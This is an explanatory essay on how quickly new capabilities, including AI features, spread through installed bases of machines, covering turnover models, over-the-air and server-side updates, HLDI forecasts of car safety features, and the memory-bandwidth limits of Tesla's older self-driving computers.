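# Hardware Replacement, Over-the-Air Updates and the Speed at Which AI Spreads

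## Two ways a new capability reaches machines already in use

People encounter most advances in artificial intelligence (AI) through a machine or a service, such as a car that brakes by itself, a phone that translates speech or a website that answers questions. A manufacturer can build a new capability into new machines, which replace old ones as owners scrap them, or a company can send it as software to machines and services that people already use. Replacing machines usually takes years, while sending software can take days. How fast AI changes work and daily life depends partly on which route a capability takes and partly on what delays its use after it arrives.

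The installed base of a kind of machine is all the units in use at a given time, whatever their age. Turnover is the replacement of old units by new ones, usually given as a share of the base per year, and the scrappage rate is the share of units that owners permanently take out of use in a year. Sales figures are a poor guide to any of these. Every unit a manufacturer sells can have a feature that nine in ten of the units in use lack.

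### Progress that needs new equipment

In 1957 the MIT economist Robert Solow proposed what became the standard way of measuring technical progress. Its central equation is y = zF(k, l), where y is output, k is capital (machines and buildings), l is labour and z is the state of technology. In this equation, a rise in z makes every machine more productive at once, a thirty-year-old lathe as much as a new one.

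Solow himself objected to this in a 1960 paper, "Investment and Technical Progress". Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, quote the objection: the older model lets old and new equipment "participate equally in technical progress", although many if not most innovations have no effect until someone builds them into new durable equipment. The 1960 model therefore moves technology out of the production equation and into the equation for capital. In Greenwood and Jovanovic's notation, output is y = F(k, l), and the capital stock changes by

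dk/dt = iq − δk

where i is investment, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out and q is the state of technology for making new equipment. A rise in q makes this year's purchases count for more and leaves last year's machines exactly as they were. A country that buys no new equipment gains nothing from it.

Economists call progress of this second kind embodied, and progress that improves old and new equipment alike disembodied. The OECD's 2001 manual on measuring productivity lists new blueprints, scientific results and ways of organising work as disembodied, and advances in the design and quality of each new vintage of capital goods as embodied.

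In a retrospective lunch talk, *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, Solow (2001) pointed out that advances in jet-engine technology could not raise productivity until airlines bought jets. He also explained why economists had ignored this idea, called embodiment, for decades. Embodiment works through the average age of equipment, which hardly changes when investment is steady, so the effect barely showed up in the statistics. It also may not matter much if firms can retrofit new technology to old capital cheaply. Solow had heard that chemical engineers design a good deal of their technology with retrofitting in mind.

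A software update is a retrofit of this kind, at a cost per machine close to zero. It turns embodied progress into disembodied progress, but only for machines whose hardware can already run the new software. Greenwood and Jovanovic point out that society pays to invent a technology once but pays to implement it for each user, in new machines and in learning how to use them. They cite an earlier estimate by Jovanovic that implementation costs in the United States exceed research costs by about 20 to 1. An update can spare users the cost of a new machine, but they still have to learn how to use the new technology.

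### How fast an installed base turns over

If the owners of a hypothetical group of 100 machines replace 10 every year, and every replacement has the new capability, the time the capability takes to spread through the group depends on which 10 machines they replace each year.

If owners always replace the oldest machines first, they swap in 10 new ones a year, so half the base is new after 5 years and all of it is new after 10.

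If machines retire at random, the first year looks the same, because nearly all the machines that fail are old ones. Later, some of the failures are themselves new machines. Once half the base is new, about 5 of the 10 units that owners retire in a year already have the capability, and replacing them adds nothing. The new share N therefore grows at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − N), which gives

N = 1 − e^(−0.1t)

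after t years. Half the base is new after about 7 years, 63% after 10, and 95% only after about 30.

Real machines retire in a pattern somewhere between oldest-first and purely random. *Measuring Capital*, the OECD's 2009 manual for national statisticians, calls it inappropriate to assume that every machine of a given vintage retires at the same age, as oldest-first replacement implies when the total number of machines is steady. Some machines suffer overwork, poor maintenance or accidents, while others run for years beyond the average. Purely random retirement is also unrealistic, because old machines fail more often. Statistics Netherlands used surveys of discarded equipment to estimate how the risk of being discarded changes with age, on a scale where 1 means constant risk and 2 means risk that rises linearly with age. Its estimates ranged from 1.13 to 2.12 for cars and other road vehicles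 and from 1.14 to 2.84 for computers.

The table adds a middle case between the two simple ones, in which the risk rises in a straight line with age and the average life is still 10 years.

| How machines retire | Years until 10% are new | Years until 50% are new | Years until 95% are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Risk rises in a straight line with age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 15.6 |
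| At random | 1.1 | 6.9 | 30.0 |

The pattern of retirement has little effect on how long a new capability takes to reach the first tenth of the base, but a large effect on how long it takes to reach the last tenth. A forecaster can therefore estimate when a capability will be common from the turnover rate alone, but needs the retirement pattern as well to estimate when the last old machines will be gone. If owners replace 5 machines a year instead of 10, every figure in the table doubles. Cars are the standard example of slow turnover, since owners in many countries keep them for well over a decade.

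The example is optimistic in assuming that every new machine has the capability, because manufacturers seldom do this from the first day. If only half of new machines have it, replacement can never raise its share of machines in use above 50%.

### Updates to machines already in use

An over-the-air (OTA) update is software that a company sends over a network to a device its owner already has, with no workshop visit. UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates to vehicles, defines the term more broadly as "any method of making data transfers wirelessly instead of using a cable". Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains in slides on the regulation that manufacturers wanted such updates so they could add new functions, including driver assistance, to cars already registered. The regulation is meant to keep a vehicle's software in line with its type approval, the official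 certificate that a model meets the rules. A carmaker may therefore be able to send a function to a million cars without being allowed to switch it on.

In a server-side update, the provider changes the software on its own computers, and everyone who connects gets the new version the next time they use the service. The user's device does not change, so an eight-year-old laptop with a web browser works as well as a new one.

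The two kinds of update have different hardware limits. An OTA update has to run on the chips, memory and sensors that the owner bought years ago. A server-side update runs in the provider's data centres, so it is limited by the provider's computing capacity, and data centres have an installed base of their own. With either kind, companies commonly use a staged rollout, sending the update to a small group first and widening it if nothing goes wrong. This takes days or weeks but protects other users from a faulty version.

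### From capable machines to machines in use

An announcement that a capability "is available on" some number of devices can mean several things. The devices may have hardware that could run it, or they may already have the software. The law may or may not allow its use where they are. Their owners may never have tried it. Multiplying four shares together keeps these apart:

reach = capable share × updated share × permitted share × share in use

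The capable share is the fraction of the installed base whose hardware can run the capability. The updated share is the fraction of capable machines that have received the software. The permitted share is the fraction of updated machines on which the law, the maker and the owner's organisation allow the capability to run. The share in use is the fraction of permitted machines on which people use it.

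Suppose 600 of 1,000 machines can run a new capability, and 90% of those, or 540, have the update. An employer or regulator allows the capability on half of these, or 270, and people use it on 20% of the 270. The capability is then in use on 54 machines, a reach of 5.4%. A company could still truthfully report that 90% of compatible devices have the update.

No factor can exceed 100%, so reach can never be larger than the smallest of the four. In the example the smallest is the share in use, at 20%, so reach would be only 20% even if the other three rose to 100%. The smallest factor also has the most room to grow. Getting the update onto the last 60 capable machines would raise the number in use from 54 to 60, while doubling the share in use would raise it to 108.

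The multiplication is exact only because each share is a fraction of the previous group. It goes wrong when the capable share comes from one survey and the usage share from another that counted all owners, including those whose machines cannot run the software. Usage among all owners already measures reach, so multiplying it by the capable share would count the hardware limit twice.

The way a capability reaches machines determines which factors change. When it comes in new machines, the capable and updated shares rise together at the pace of turnover, because the software is installed at the factory. An OTA update can raise the updated share from zero to nearly 100% in weeks but doesn't change the capable share. With a server-side update, both shares are close to 100% from the start among people who have a connected device, so further spread depends on permission and use.

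Reach is a count of machines, but some machines do more work than others. Utilisation is the amount of work one machine does in a period, such as the miles a car covers in a year. If 10% of machines have a capability and each does twice as much work as a machine without it, they do 18% of the total work.

### The S-shaped curve

Studies of new products and methods have repeatedly found that use grows slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. The classic study is of hybrid maize seed in the United States. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve, the simplest S-shape, to the figures for each state and crop-reporting district. This let him describe the differences between places with three numbers: the origin (when the spread began), the slope (how fast it went) and the ceiling (where it stopped). Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, dated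 the start of the spread to the year in which hybrids covered 10% of an area's maize acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The ceiling was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but only 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell most, and farmers switched faster and in greater numbers where the extra yield was worth more.

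*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969) explains the S-curve by assuming that a person's chance of buying for the first time depends on how many others have already bought, because some buyers act on their own and others imitate. If F is the share who have bought, it grows at the rate (p + qF)(1 − F), where p is the strength of independent buying and q that of imitation. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. Without imitation (q = 0), the curve becomes 1 − e^(−pt), the formula for random replacement. So when machines are replaced only because they break down, a new feature spreads fastest on the first day. An S-curve in a fleet of machines comes from buyers gradually coming to want the feature or manufacturers phasing it in.

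### What counts as gradual and what as abrupt

A sudden advance in an AI laboratory might bring equally sudden change outside it, or the machines, rules and habits already in place might spread the change over years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that forecasts often treat as one: a capability first exists, companies build it into widely used products, and it measurably changes the economy or society. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, since they are predicting different events. AI forecasters disagree sharply about how long the gaps between these events will last.

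Turnover and updates mainly affect the gap between the first event and the second, which is conveniently measured in years. *Time for a Change*, Grübler's survey of how innovations spread, uses the time a technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent. American canals took 31 years. Cars took 12 years to replace horses, and catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, also took 12 years to spread through the American car fleet. Grübler attributes the matching figures to the similar working lives of horses and cars, about 10 to 12 years. In the middle row of the replacement table, where the average life is 10 years, the new share also takes about 12 years to go from 10% to 90%.

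For AI, the time from 10% to 50% of the whole installed base is a more useful measure than the time from 10% to 90%, because many AI capabilities are too recent to have come near 90% and some will level off below it. On a symmetrical S-curve that ends near 100%, the shorter climb takes half as long, so Grübler's 12 years become 6. The made-up base of 100 machines takes 4 to 6 years to make the same climb, depending on how its machines retire.

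Spread is gradual if the climb from 10% to 50% of the base takes four years or more, since four years is the shortest time that climb could take through replacement alone when machines last 10 years. It is abrupt if the climb takes a year or less. That is shorter than the budget cycle of most employers and governments, so few of them could respond before half the base had changed. For anything in between, it is best to give just the number of years. A capability that levels off below 50% has a ceiling but no time from 10% to 50%. The time a capability takes to reach its first 10%, which Griliches called the origin, is a separate matter.

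The result also depends on which share a forecaster tracks. The share of phones of a popular model that have been updated can rise from 10% to 50% within weeks, which is abrupt by this definition. The share of all phones on which anyone uses the new feature takes years to make the same increase.

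## Safety features built into American cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when the car is about to hit something ahead and the driver has not reacted. It needs sensors at the front of the car and a computer that can work the brakes. Carmakers install this equipment at the factory, and almost no owners add it to older cars. The same is true of most safety features of the past thirty years, so they spread no faster than Americans replace their cars. Some carmakers now send software updates that improve cars they have already sold, but drivers have had to buy a newer car to get these features.

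### How fast Americans replace their cars

According to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), Americans had 289 million light vehicles (cars, SUVs, vans and pickup trucks), with an average age of 12.8 years. In 2024 they registered just over 16 million new ones and scrapped about 13 million, or 4.5% of the fleet, so the fleet grew by about 3 million. New vehicles therefore make up about 5.5% of the fleet each year.

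The average age of vehicles in use is well below the age at which owners scrap them. These rates imply that a typical vehicle lasts roughly 18 to 22 years, nearly twice as long as cars did in Grübler's figures on catalytic converters.

At this pace, a feature's share of the fleet can rise by at most about 5.5 percentage points a year, even if every new vehicle has it. Going from 10% to 50% takes at least 7 years if owners scrap only vehicles without the feature, and almost 11 if they scrap vehicles at random. Both exceed the four-year threshold for gradual spread. A feature available only in new cars therefore cannot spread abruptly through the American fleet unless owners replace cars far faster than they do now.

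Cars on American roads are getting older. Kirchner (2026), in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*, quotes a Toyota executive, David Christ, who put their average age at a record 13 years in December 2026. The average asking price for a new vehicle was then $52,635, and Christ said many households ask themselves, "can I afford to replace what I'm driving?" Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts 16.1 million sales for 2026, about the same as in 2024.

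National averages also hide large differences between places. The average vehicle in Montana is more than five years older than the national average, according to S&P Global Mobility, so a feature that is common nationally may still be unusual there.

### How the Highway Loss Data Institute makes its forecasts

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) is a nonprofit organisation that collects data on insurance claims. Since 2012 it has regularly forecast how long safety features will take to spread through the American fleet. The method in Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) has six steps:

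1. For every model line in every model year, HLDI records whether a feature is standard, optional or not available.
2. HLDI matches this list to S&P's counts of registered vehicles, which run from 1976 to 2023. A popular model counts for more than a rare one, and a model that owners have mostly scrapped counts for little. For 2023 the data cover the latest 40 model years.
3. HLDI estimates how many buyers paid for the feature where it was optional. Thirteen manufacturers supplied vehicle identification numbers that reveal what each car has. For other cars, HLDI uses the rate among vehicles of the same model year, size, class and price where it can, and regression estimates where it cannot.
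4. To project new registrations, HLDI averages the figures for 2018, 2019 and 2021 to 2023, leaving out the pandemic year 2020. It then adds 0.7% a year, the average growth over the past 30 years.
5. To project how many vehicles will disappear, HLDI calculates how much registrations of a model year typically fall between one age and the next, such as from 10 to 11 years. It applies these attrition rates to future years, and lowers them by 0.19% for each successive model year because cars have been lasting longer.
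6. HLDI fits a curve to the past data, using only the calendar year and the model year to predict what share of vehicles has the feature, and extends it to 2050.

The curve in the last step has the form

share = Φ(a + b × calendar year + c × model year)

where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution and a, b and c are numbers that HLDI estimates from the data. The share of the whole fleet is the average over all model years, weighted by how many vehicles of each are still registered.

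The third step makes a large difference. In 2023 AEB was standard on 20.6% of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7%, so it was available on 36.3%. HLDI estimated that 27.5% had it, so about 44% of buyers who could choose it did. A feature reaches half the fleet one to five years later when only the vehicles that have it are counted, instead of all those on which it was available.

The curve can approach 100% but never reach it, so HLDI forecasts when a feature will reach 95% of vehicles. HLDI also notes that some owners may keep old cars as collectables indefinitely.

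### Decades from first sale to most of the fleet

The next table gives HLDI's results for eight features. The shares for 2023 and the dates for reaching 95% come from the 2024 forecast. The shares for 2029 come from HLDI's 2025 update, as reported by the National Safety Council, an American safety charity.

| Feature | First model year | Share of vehicles, 2023 | Forecast share, 2029 | Forecast year for 95% |
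|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 57% | 78% | 2040 |
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | 47% | 68% | 2043 |
| Front crash prevention (warning, braking or both) | 2000 | 32% | 59% | 2044 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 30% | 56% | 2045 |
| AEB | 2006 | 28% | 55% | 2045 |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 28% | 54% | 2045 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | 7% | 16% | after 2050 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 5% | 24% | after 2050 |

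Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, has spread further. It was standard or optional on 80% of registered vehicles in 2023, and HLDI expects 95% in 2034. The 80% slightly overstates how many vehicles have it, because HLDI had too little data to estimate how many buyers of older cars chose it as an option.

AEB first appeared in the 2006 model year and reached 10% of vehicles in about 2019, judging by HLDI's estimates of 5% for 2018 and 28% for 2023. The 2024 forecast puts it at 51% in 2028, so the climb from 10% to 50% would take eight or nine years, compared with about 13 years to reach the first 10%. In the 2015 model year, AEB was standard on only 6% of model lines and optional on 33%. Replacing cars faster would have done little to spread AEB while so few new cars had it.

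That has since changed. HLDI expects AEB to gain more than 4.5 percentage points a year between 2023 and 2028, close to the maximum of 5.5 that replacement allows. Further pressure on carmakers can now add little, because most new cars already have AEB.

Lane centring is the closest of these features to automated driving. It steers the car within its lane while adaptive cruise control keeps the car's distance from the one ahead, and the driver supervises. In 2023 it was available on 12% of registered vehicles, but only 5% had it. It was standard on 23% of model lines in the 2023 model year, so most of its spread still depends on what carmakers and buyers choose.

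### Testing the replacement models on stability control

Stability control is a good test of the two simple replacement models, in which owners scrap either the oldest vehicles first or vehicles at random. Nearly every new vehicle has had it since September 2011, when the federal government began requiring it on new light vehicles. The main exceptions were pickup trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which had it by the 2017 model year.

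According to HLDI's first forecast, of January 2012, stability control took 16 years from its introduction in 1995 to become available on 25% of vehicles (Automotive Fleet, *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years*, 2012). The starting point is therefore 2011, when 75 of every 100 vehicles lacked it. Suppose that each year after that, owners scrapped 4.5% of the fleet and the fleet grew by 1%, as in 2024.

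If the oldest vehicles were always scrapped first, about 18 of the original 75 would still be in use in 2023, compared with about 43 if vehicles were scrapped at random.

| | Share with stability control, 2023 | Year the share passes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 84% | 2026 |
| HLDI | 80% | 2034 (forecast) |
| At random | 62% | 2060 |

Until 2023 the fleet behaved much more like the oldest-first model. HLDI expects it to fall behind that model at the end, taking 11 years rather than three to go from 80% to 95%, because some old cars stay on the road long after most others of their age have gone.

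### How good the forecasts have been

Some of HLDI's forecasts are now old enough to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's parent organisation, published forecasts for 2023 in *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019). The table compares these, and two of the dates forecast in 2012, with the 2024 results.

| What HLDI forecast | Earlier forecast | 2024 estimate or forecast |
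|---|---|---|
| AEB, share of vehicles in 2023 | 24% (made in 2019) | 28% |
| Rear cameras, share of vehicles in 2023 | more than half (made in 2019) | 57% |
| Curve-adaptive headlights, share of vehicles in 2023 | 10% (made in 2019) | 7% |
| Stability control, year it reaches 95% | 2029 (made in 2012) | 2034 |
| Forward collision warning, year it reaches 95% | 2049 (made in 2012) | 2044 |

The forecasts for 2023 were close, though some were too low and others too high. HLDI expected AEB to gain 19 percentage points in five years, and it gained about 23. Curve-adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering, did worse than expected because the share of model lines that had them as standard fell between the 2015 and 2020 model years. HLDI suggests that ordinary LED headlights had become good enough to earn the top safety rating without turning.

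The date by which HLDI expected 95% of cars to have stability control moved five years later, and the date for collision warning moved five years earlier. By January 2012 the law required stability control on new cars, so HLDI knew what share of future new cars would have it. That date could move later only if the fleet turned over more slowly than HLDI had assumed, or if HLDI changed its data or method, which it has partly done. HLDI did not know how soon carmakers would fit collision warning, and they did so faster than it had expected.

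The improvement for collision warning is more than five years, because the two dates measure different things. The 2012 date was for when the feature would be standard or optional on 95% of vehicles, while the 2024 date is for when 95% will have it, which is harder to reach.

The forecast dates also shift by a year or two between editions. Automotive Fleet reported another HLDI forecast in which rear cameras would reach 95% in 2039 and blind spot monitoring in 2043, one and two years earlier than in the 2024 edition. A 95% date two decades away is best read as accurate to within about five years.

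### What mandates and pledges changed

A mandate determines the share of new cars that have a feature, but it does not change how quickly owners replace old ones. Rear cameras were standard on 10% of model lines in the 2011 model year and optional on another 53%. The government required them on new vehicles from May 2018, and by the 2023 model year they were standard on 98%. HLDI does not expect them to reach 95% of vehicles on the road until 2040, 22 years after the rule took effect.

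Twenty carmakers voluntarily pledged to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, that nearly all their new vehicles would have automatic emergency braking (AEB) by the production year that began in September 2022. AEB was standard on 78% of model lines in the 2023 model year, compared with 52% for blind spot monitoring, a feature without such a pledge.

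IIHS concluded that mandates and pledges have a powerful effect, because rear cameras spread faster after the government announced a mandate and AEB spread faster after the industry announced a pledge. This before-and-after comparison does not show how much of the speed-up would have happened anyway. Lane departure warning had no pledge, yet HLDI's shares for it in 2023 and 2029 are almost identical to those for AEB. Carmakers can run both from the same forward-facing camera, so the AEB pledge may have helped lane departure warning spread too. The cameras may also have been getting cheap enough that carmakers would have fitted both without a pledge.

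Safety ratings also push carmakers to make safer cars, since a good rating helps sell them. In a frontal crash test that IIHS introduced in 1995, the share of tested vehicles earning a good rating rose by about 2 percentage points a year. In a harder test from 2012, it rose by 6 points a year. The fleet still lagged far behind, and 23 years after the 1995 test began, only 64% of registered vehicles had a good rating in it.

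Safety features keep changing after they are introduced. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, compared crash records with lists of each car's equipment. Its *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* reports that vehicles with AEB had up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, with the largest reductions in 2021 to 2023 models. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) adds that AEB has worked less well at night, which is why regulators are introducing stricter standards. The 28% of vehicles that had AEB in 2023 therefore included many with weaker versions. A better version that comes only in new cars starts from zero and spreads as slowly as the first one did.

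### What longer car lives changed

The average American vehicle was 11.4 years old in 2014, according to Claims Journal's *Average U.S. Vehicle Age Approaching 13 Years, New Report Shows* (2025), and is now about 13. Between 2015 and 2025, owners scrapped vehicles at an average rate about one-fifth lower than in the previous 15 years, according to an industry analysis reported in aftermarket MATTERS's *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026). This kept about 22 million additional vehicles on the road.

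Most of those 22 million vehicles were probably too old to have stability control as standard. Roughly 58 million vehicles, or 20% of the fleet of 289 million, lack it. If owners had scrapped another 22 million of these, the share without it would have been about 13%. This difference is the most that lower scrappage could explain, because some of the 22 million would have had stability control. A difference of that size would account for several years of the slip from 2029 to 2034, since HLDI expects the share of vehicles with stability control to rise by little more than a percentage point a year over the next decade.

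HLDI tested its forecasts and found that small changes in attrition over time made very little difference to them. But the scrappage rate fell by one-fifth, which is not a small change, and the fall lasted a decade.

Safety features may keep cars in use longer. Earlier HLDI studies found that vehicles with stability control stay on the road longer than those without it, as do Hondas and Subarus with effective collision avoidance. This keeps more of the equipped cars in use, but owners also buy new cars less often, which slows the spread of newer features. HLDI left this effect out of its forecasts.

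Safety rules could also raise car prices and so slow the replacement they depend on. Critics, including some members of Congress, argue that safety technology makes new cars more expensive, Axios reported. If they are right, some owners will keep older cars longer because of the rules. The size of this effect is unclear, and rising prices have other causes.

### Counting miles instead of vehicles

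HLDI counts registered vehicles, so a pickup driven twice a month counts as much as a new car driven to work every day. Newer cars cover more miles a year on average than older ones, so cars with a new feature account for a larger share of the miles Americans drive than of the vehicles they own.

If s is the share of vehicles with a feature, and each of them covers r times as many miles as a vehicle without it, then

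share of miles = rs / (rs + 1 − s)

If the average vehicle with AEB covers 1.5 times as many miles as the average vehicle without it (r = 1.5), vehicles with AEB would have covered 37% of miles in 2023, when 28% of vehicles had it. In 2028, with AEB on 51% of vehicles, they would cover 61%. If r is 1.25, the two shares are 33% and 57%.

If r is 1.5, half of all miles are driven in cars with AEB once 40% of vehicles have it. Under HLDI's forecast, that happens in 2025 or 2026, about two years before half of all vehicles have AEB. The spread is still gradual when measured by miles, taking about seven years to go from 10% to 50%, compared with eight or nine years when measured by vehicles.

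The advantage also shrinks over time. When AEB is new, only new cars have it, and the difference in mileage is at its largest. As those cars age, their owners drive them less, and r falls towards 1. By the time 90% of vehicles have a feature, the two measures differ by only a few percentage points. The last cars without stability control will be old ones that cover few miles, so they will make up a smaller share of miles driven than of registered cars.

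Even on the miles measure, the benefits build up slowly. A 2023 study by Naumann and colleagues, summarised by the National Safety Council, modelled the spread of driver assistance features and the crashes they would prevent. In its most likely scenario, the features prevent about 249,400 deaths in the United States between 2021 and 2050, with a range from 152,100 to 298,300 depending on the assumptions. Annual road deaths still stay roughly stable over the 30 years, and injuries rise slightly.

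## Tesla's driving software and the limits of older computers

American drivers had to buy a newer car to get automatic braking or lane centring. Tesla has spent more than a decade trying to avoid this by sending driver assistance to cars it has already sold. On an earnings call in October 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that self-driving would spread "like a shock wave", because millions of Teslas needed only a software update, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet. If he was right, self-driving would spread faster than features that require a new car, which take at least seven years to go from 10% to 50% of the American fleet. Six months later Musk said that about 4 million Teslas could not drive themselves with the computers they had.

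The software is called Full Self-Driving (FSD), and owners pay extra for it. It steers, brakes and follows a route through city streets, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla calls this version supervised. Musk had promised an unsupervised version, in which nobody in the car needs to pay attention.

### How an update reaches a car

The manufacturer tests the new software and adds a digital signature, which lets the car reject software from anyone else. The car downloads the file over Wi-Fi or a mobile network and typically stores it next to the version it is running. The owner agrees to install it immediately or picks a later time, usually overnight, because nobody can drive the car while its computers restart. If the new version fails its checks, the car goes back to the old one.

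The manufacturer also decides which cars get an update and when. Carmakers have a stronger reason than phone makers to release updates in stages, because a faulty braking update could kill someone.

### Driver assistance and recalls by download

Tesla delivered its first Model S in 2012 and began sending software improvements to it the same year. In October 2014 it started building a camera, a radar and ultrasonic sensors into new cars. A year later it sent those cars an update that switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the one ahead. Cars bought in the summer of 2014 could not get Autopilot because they lacked the sensors. The update could add the feature to a year's worth of cars at once because Tesla had already built in the hardware.

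Downloads also changed how Tesla handles recalls. In the United States, manufacturers must fix recalled safety defects free of charge, but the fix doesn't have to happen in a workshop. In January 2014 Tesla recalled about 29,000 cars whose charging adapters could overheat, and its main remedy was software that lowered the current. In May 2018 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found that a Model 3 needed an unusually long 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour. Tesla changed the braking software, and within about a week the same car stopped in 133 feet.

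The largest of these recalls, in December 2023, covered just over 2 million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States. NHTSA had found that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention, and Tesla sent stronger warnings in an over-the-air update. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because cars that had it were still crashing. It noted that one part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy for drivers to reverse. Even if nearly every car had received the update, some people may therefore have been driving without the full fix.

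How long a staged rollout takes depends mostly on whether the software is ready. Tesla gave a small group of drivers an early version of FSD for city streets in October 2020, but did not make it available to all North American buyers until November 2022. The rollout of the latest version, version 15 (v15), is moving faster. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉FSD新版本“抛下”老车型* (2026) that Tesla sent v15 to its early-access group on 21 November 2026 and planned a wide release in December.

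### A software fix that needed a dealer

Hyundai and Kia had a software fix for car theft but could not send it to their cars over the air. They had sold about 8.3 million cars in the United States without an immobiliser, the device that stops an engine from starting without the right key. Videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media from 2021, and thefts rose steeply. In February 2023 the companies offered a free update that makes the alarm sound for longer and stops the car from starting unless the key is in the ignition. Owners had to take their cars to a dealer to have it installed, which usually took under an hour.

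By the end of 2023 only about 30% of eligible cars had the update, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute. Hyundai put its own figure at about 60% in the summer of 2024, nearly a year and a half after the offer began.

The Institute found that theft claims were 53% less frequent for updated cars than for the same models without the update. With 30% of cars updated, that implies about 16% fewer thefts across the whole group (0.30 × 0.53), and with 60% updated, about 32% fewer. Those figures are rough, because owners who visit a dealer for the update may also park more carefully. Vandalism claims were more frequent for updated cars, probably because thieves still broke into them and then failed to start them. Drivers also had to lock the car with the key fob to switch the protection on, so some updated cars were unprotected.

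Some of the cars could not run the software, so their owners got steering-wheel locks instead. The original problem was missing hardware, and in December 2025, after nearly three years, Hyundai and Kia agreed with a group of American states to offer a new part, a metal sleeve that protects the ignition lock. Owners who already had the software could get it too.

### What Tesla promised about its computers

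Tesla told buyers in 2016 that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware", according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). Those cars had a computer called Hardware 2. According to Quartz, it proved too weak, and Tesla replaced it with Hardware 3 for free for people who had bought Full Self-Driving (FSD).

From 2019 Tesla built Hardware 3 into new cars and again said the cars had everything they would need for full autonomy. It began switching to Hardware 4, also called AI4, in early 2023, but its German factory kept building cars with Hardware 3 until spring 2024. FSD cost up to $15,000, and many buyers paid in advance for software that did not yet exist.

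Tesla backed away from this promise over 15 months. In January 2025 Musk said the company would have to upgrade the computers of people who had bought FSD, a job he called "painful and difficult". That October the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said, "We've not completely given up on hardware 3" (Electrek, 2025). In April 2026 Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" and that "memory bandwidth is the choke point", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability*.

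### Why memory bandwidth limits a driving model

A driving model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. The chip multiplies camera data by these weights to work out how to steer and brake. The list is too long to fit on the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, so the weights sit in separate memory chips and the computer has to fetch them each time the model runs. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the computer can fetch per second.

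The longest list a car can use therefore depends on the bandwidth and on how often the model has to run:

largest model = bandwidth ÷ runs per second

A faster processor does not help if it spends its time waiting for weights, and neither does more memory, because the extra weights would arrive too late.

Tesla said in 2019 that each Hardware 3 chip could move 68 gigabytes per second. Hardware 4 moves 224, which makes it about three times as fast, not eight. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that at Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026, Musk blamed the discrepancy on a fault in a controller on the chip, which Tesla had based on another company's design. That would reduce Hardware 3's effective bandwidth to about 28 gigabytes per second.

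The next table shows what this means for a hypothetical model that runs 20 times a second.

| Computer | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Largest model at 20 runs a second (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3, as designed | 68 | 3.4 |
| Hardware 3, with the fault | 28 | 1.4 |
| Hardware 4 | 224 | 11.2 |

Real models have to be smaller than this, because camera images and intermediate results use some of the same bandwidth, but the ratio of eight to one still holds. Tesla's engineers can improve the software for Hardware 3 every month, but they cannot increase its memory bandwidth.

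Musk did not say when Tesla had learned of the fault. This could matter in court, because a judge may treat a defective part differently from a wrong guess about how much computing power self-driving would need. About 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined a Dutch campaign that is preparing legal action.

### What the smaller version gives up

In April 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving software, promised Hardware 3 owners a "distilled version" of v14, the software that Hardware 4 cars were then running. Tesla started releasing it as v14 Lite that summer. Distillation trains a small model to copy the decisions of a large one. The small model learns faster than it would from raw driving data, because the large model's decisions already reflect what matters in each scene.

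The copy is usually closest to the original in ordinary situations, which fill most of the training data. A model with fewer weights has less capacity for rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but a car must handle these to do without a driver. Engineers can also shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes every calculation a little less exact. Another option is to run the model less often. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.4 metres between decisions if the model runs 20 times a second, and 2.8 metres if it runs 10 times.

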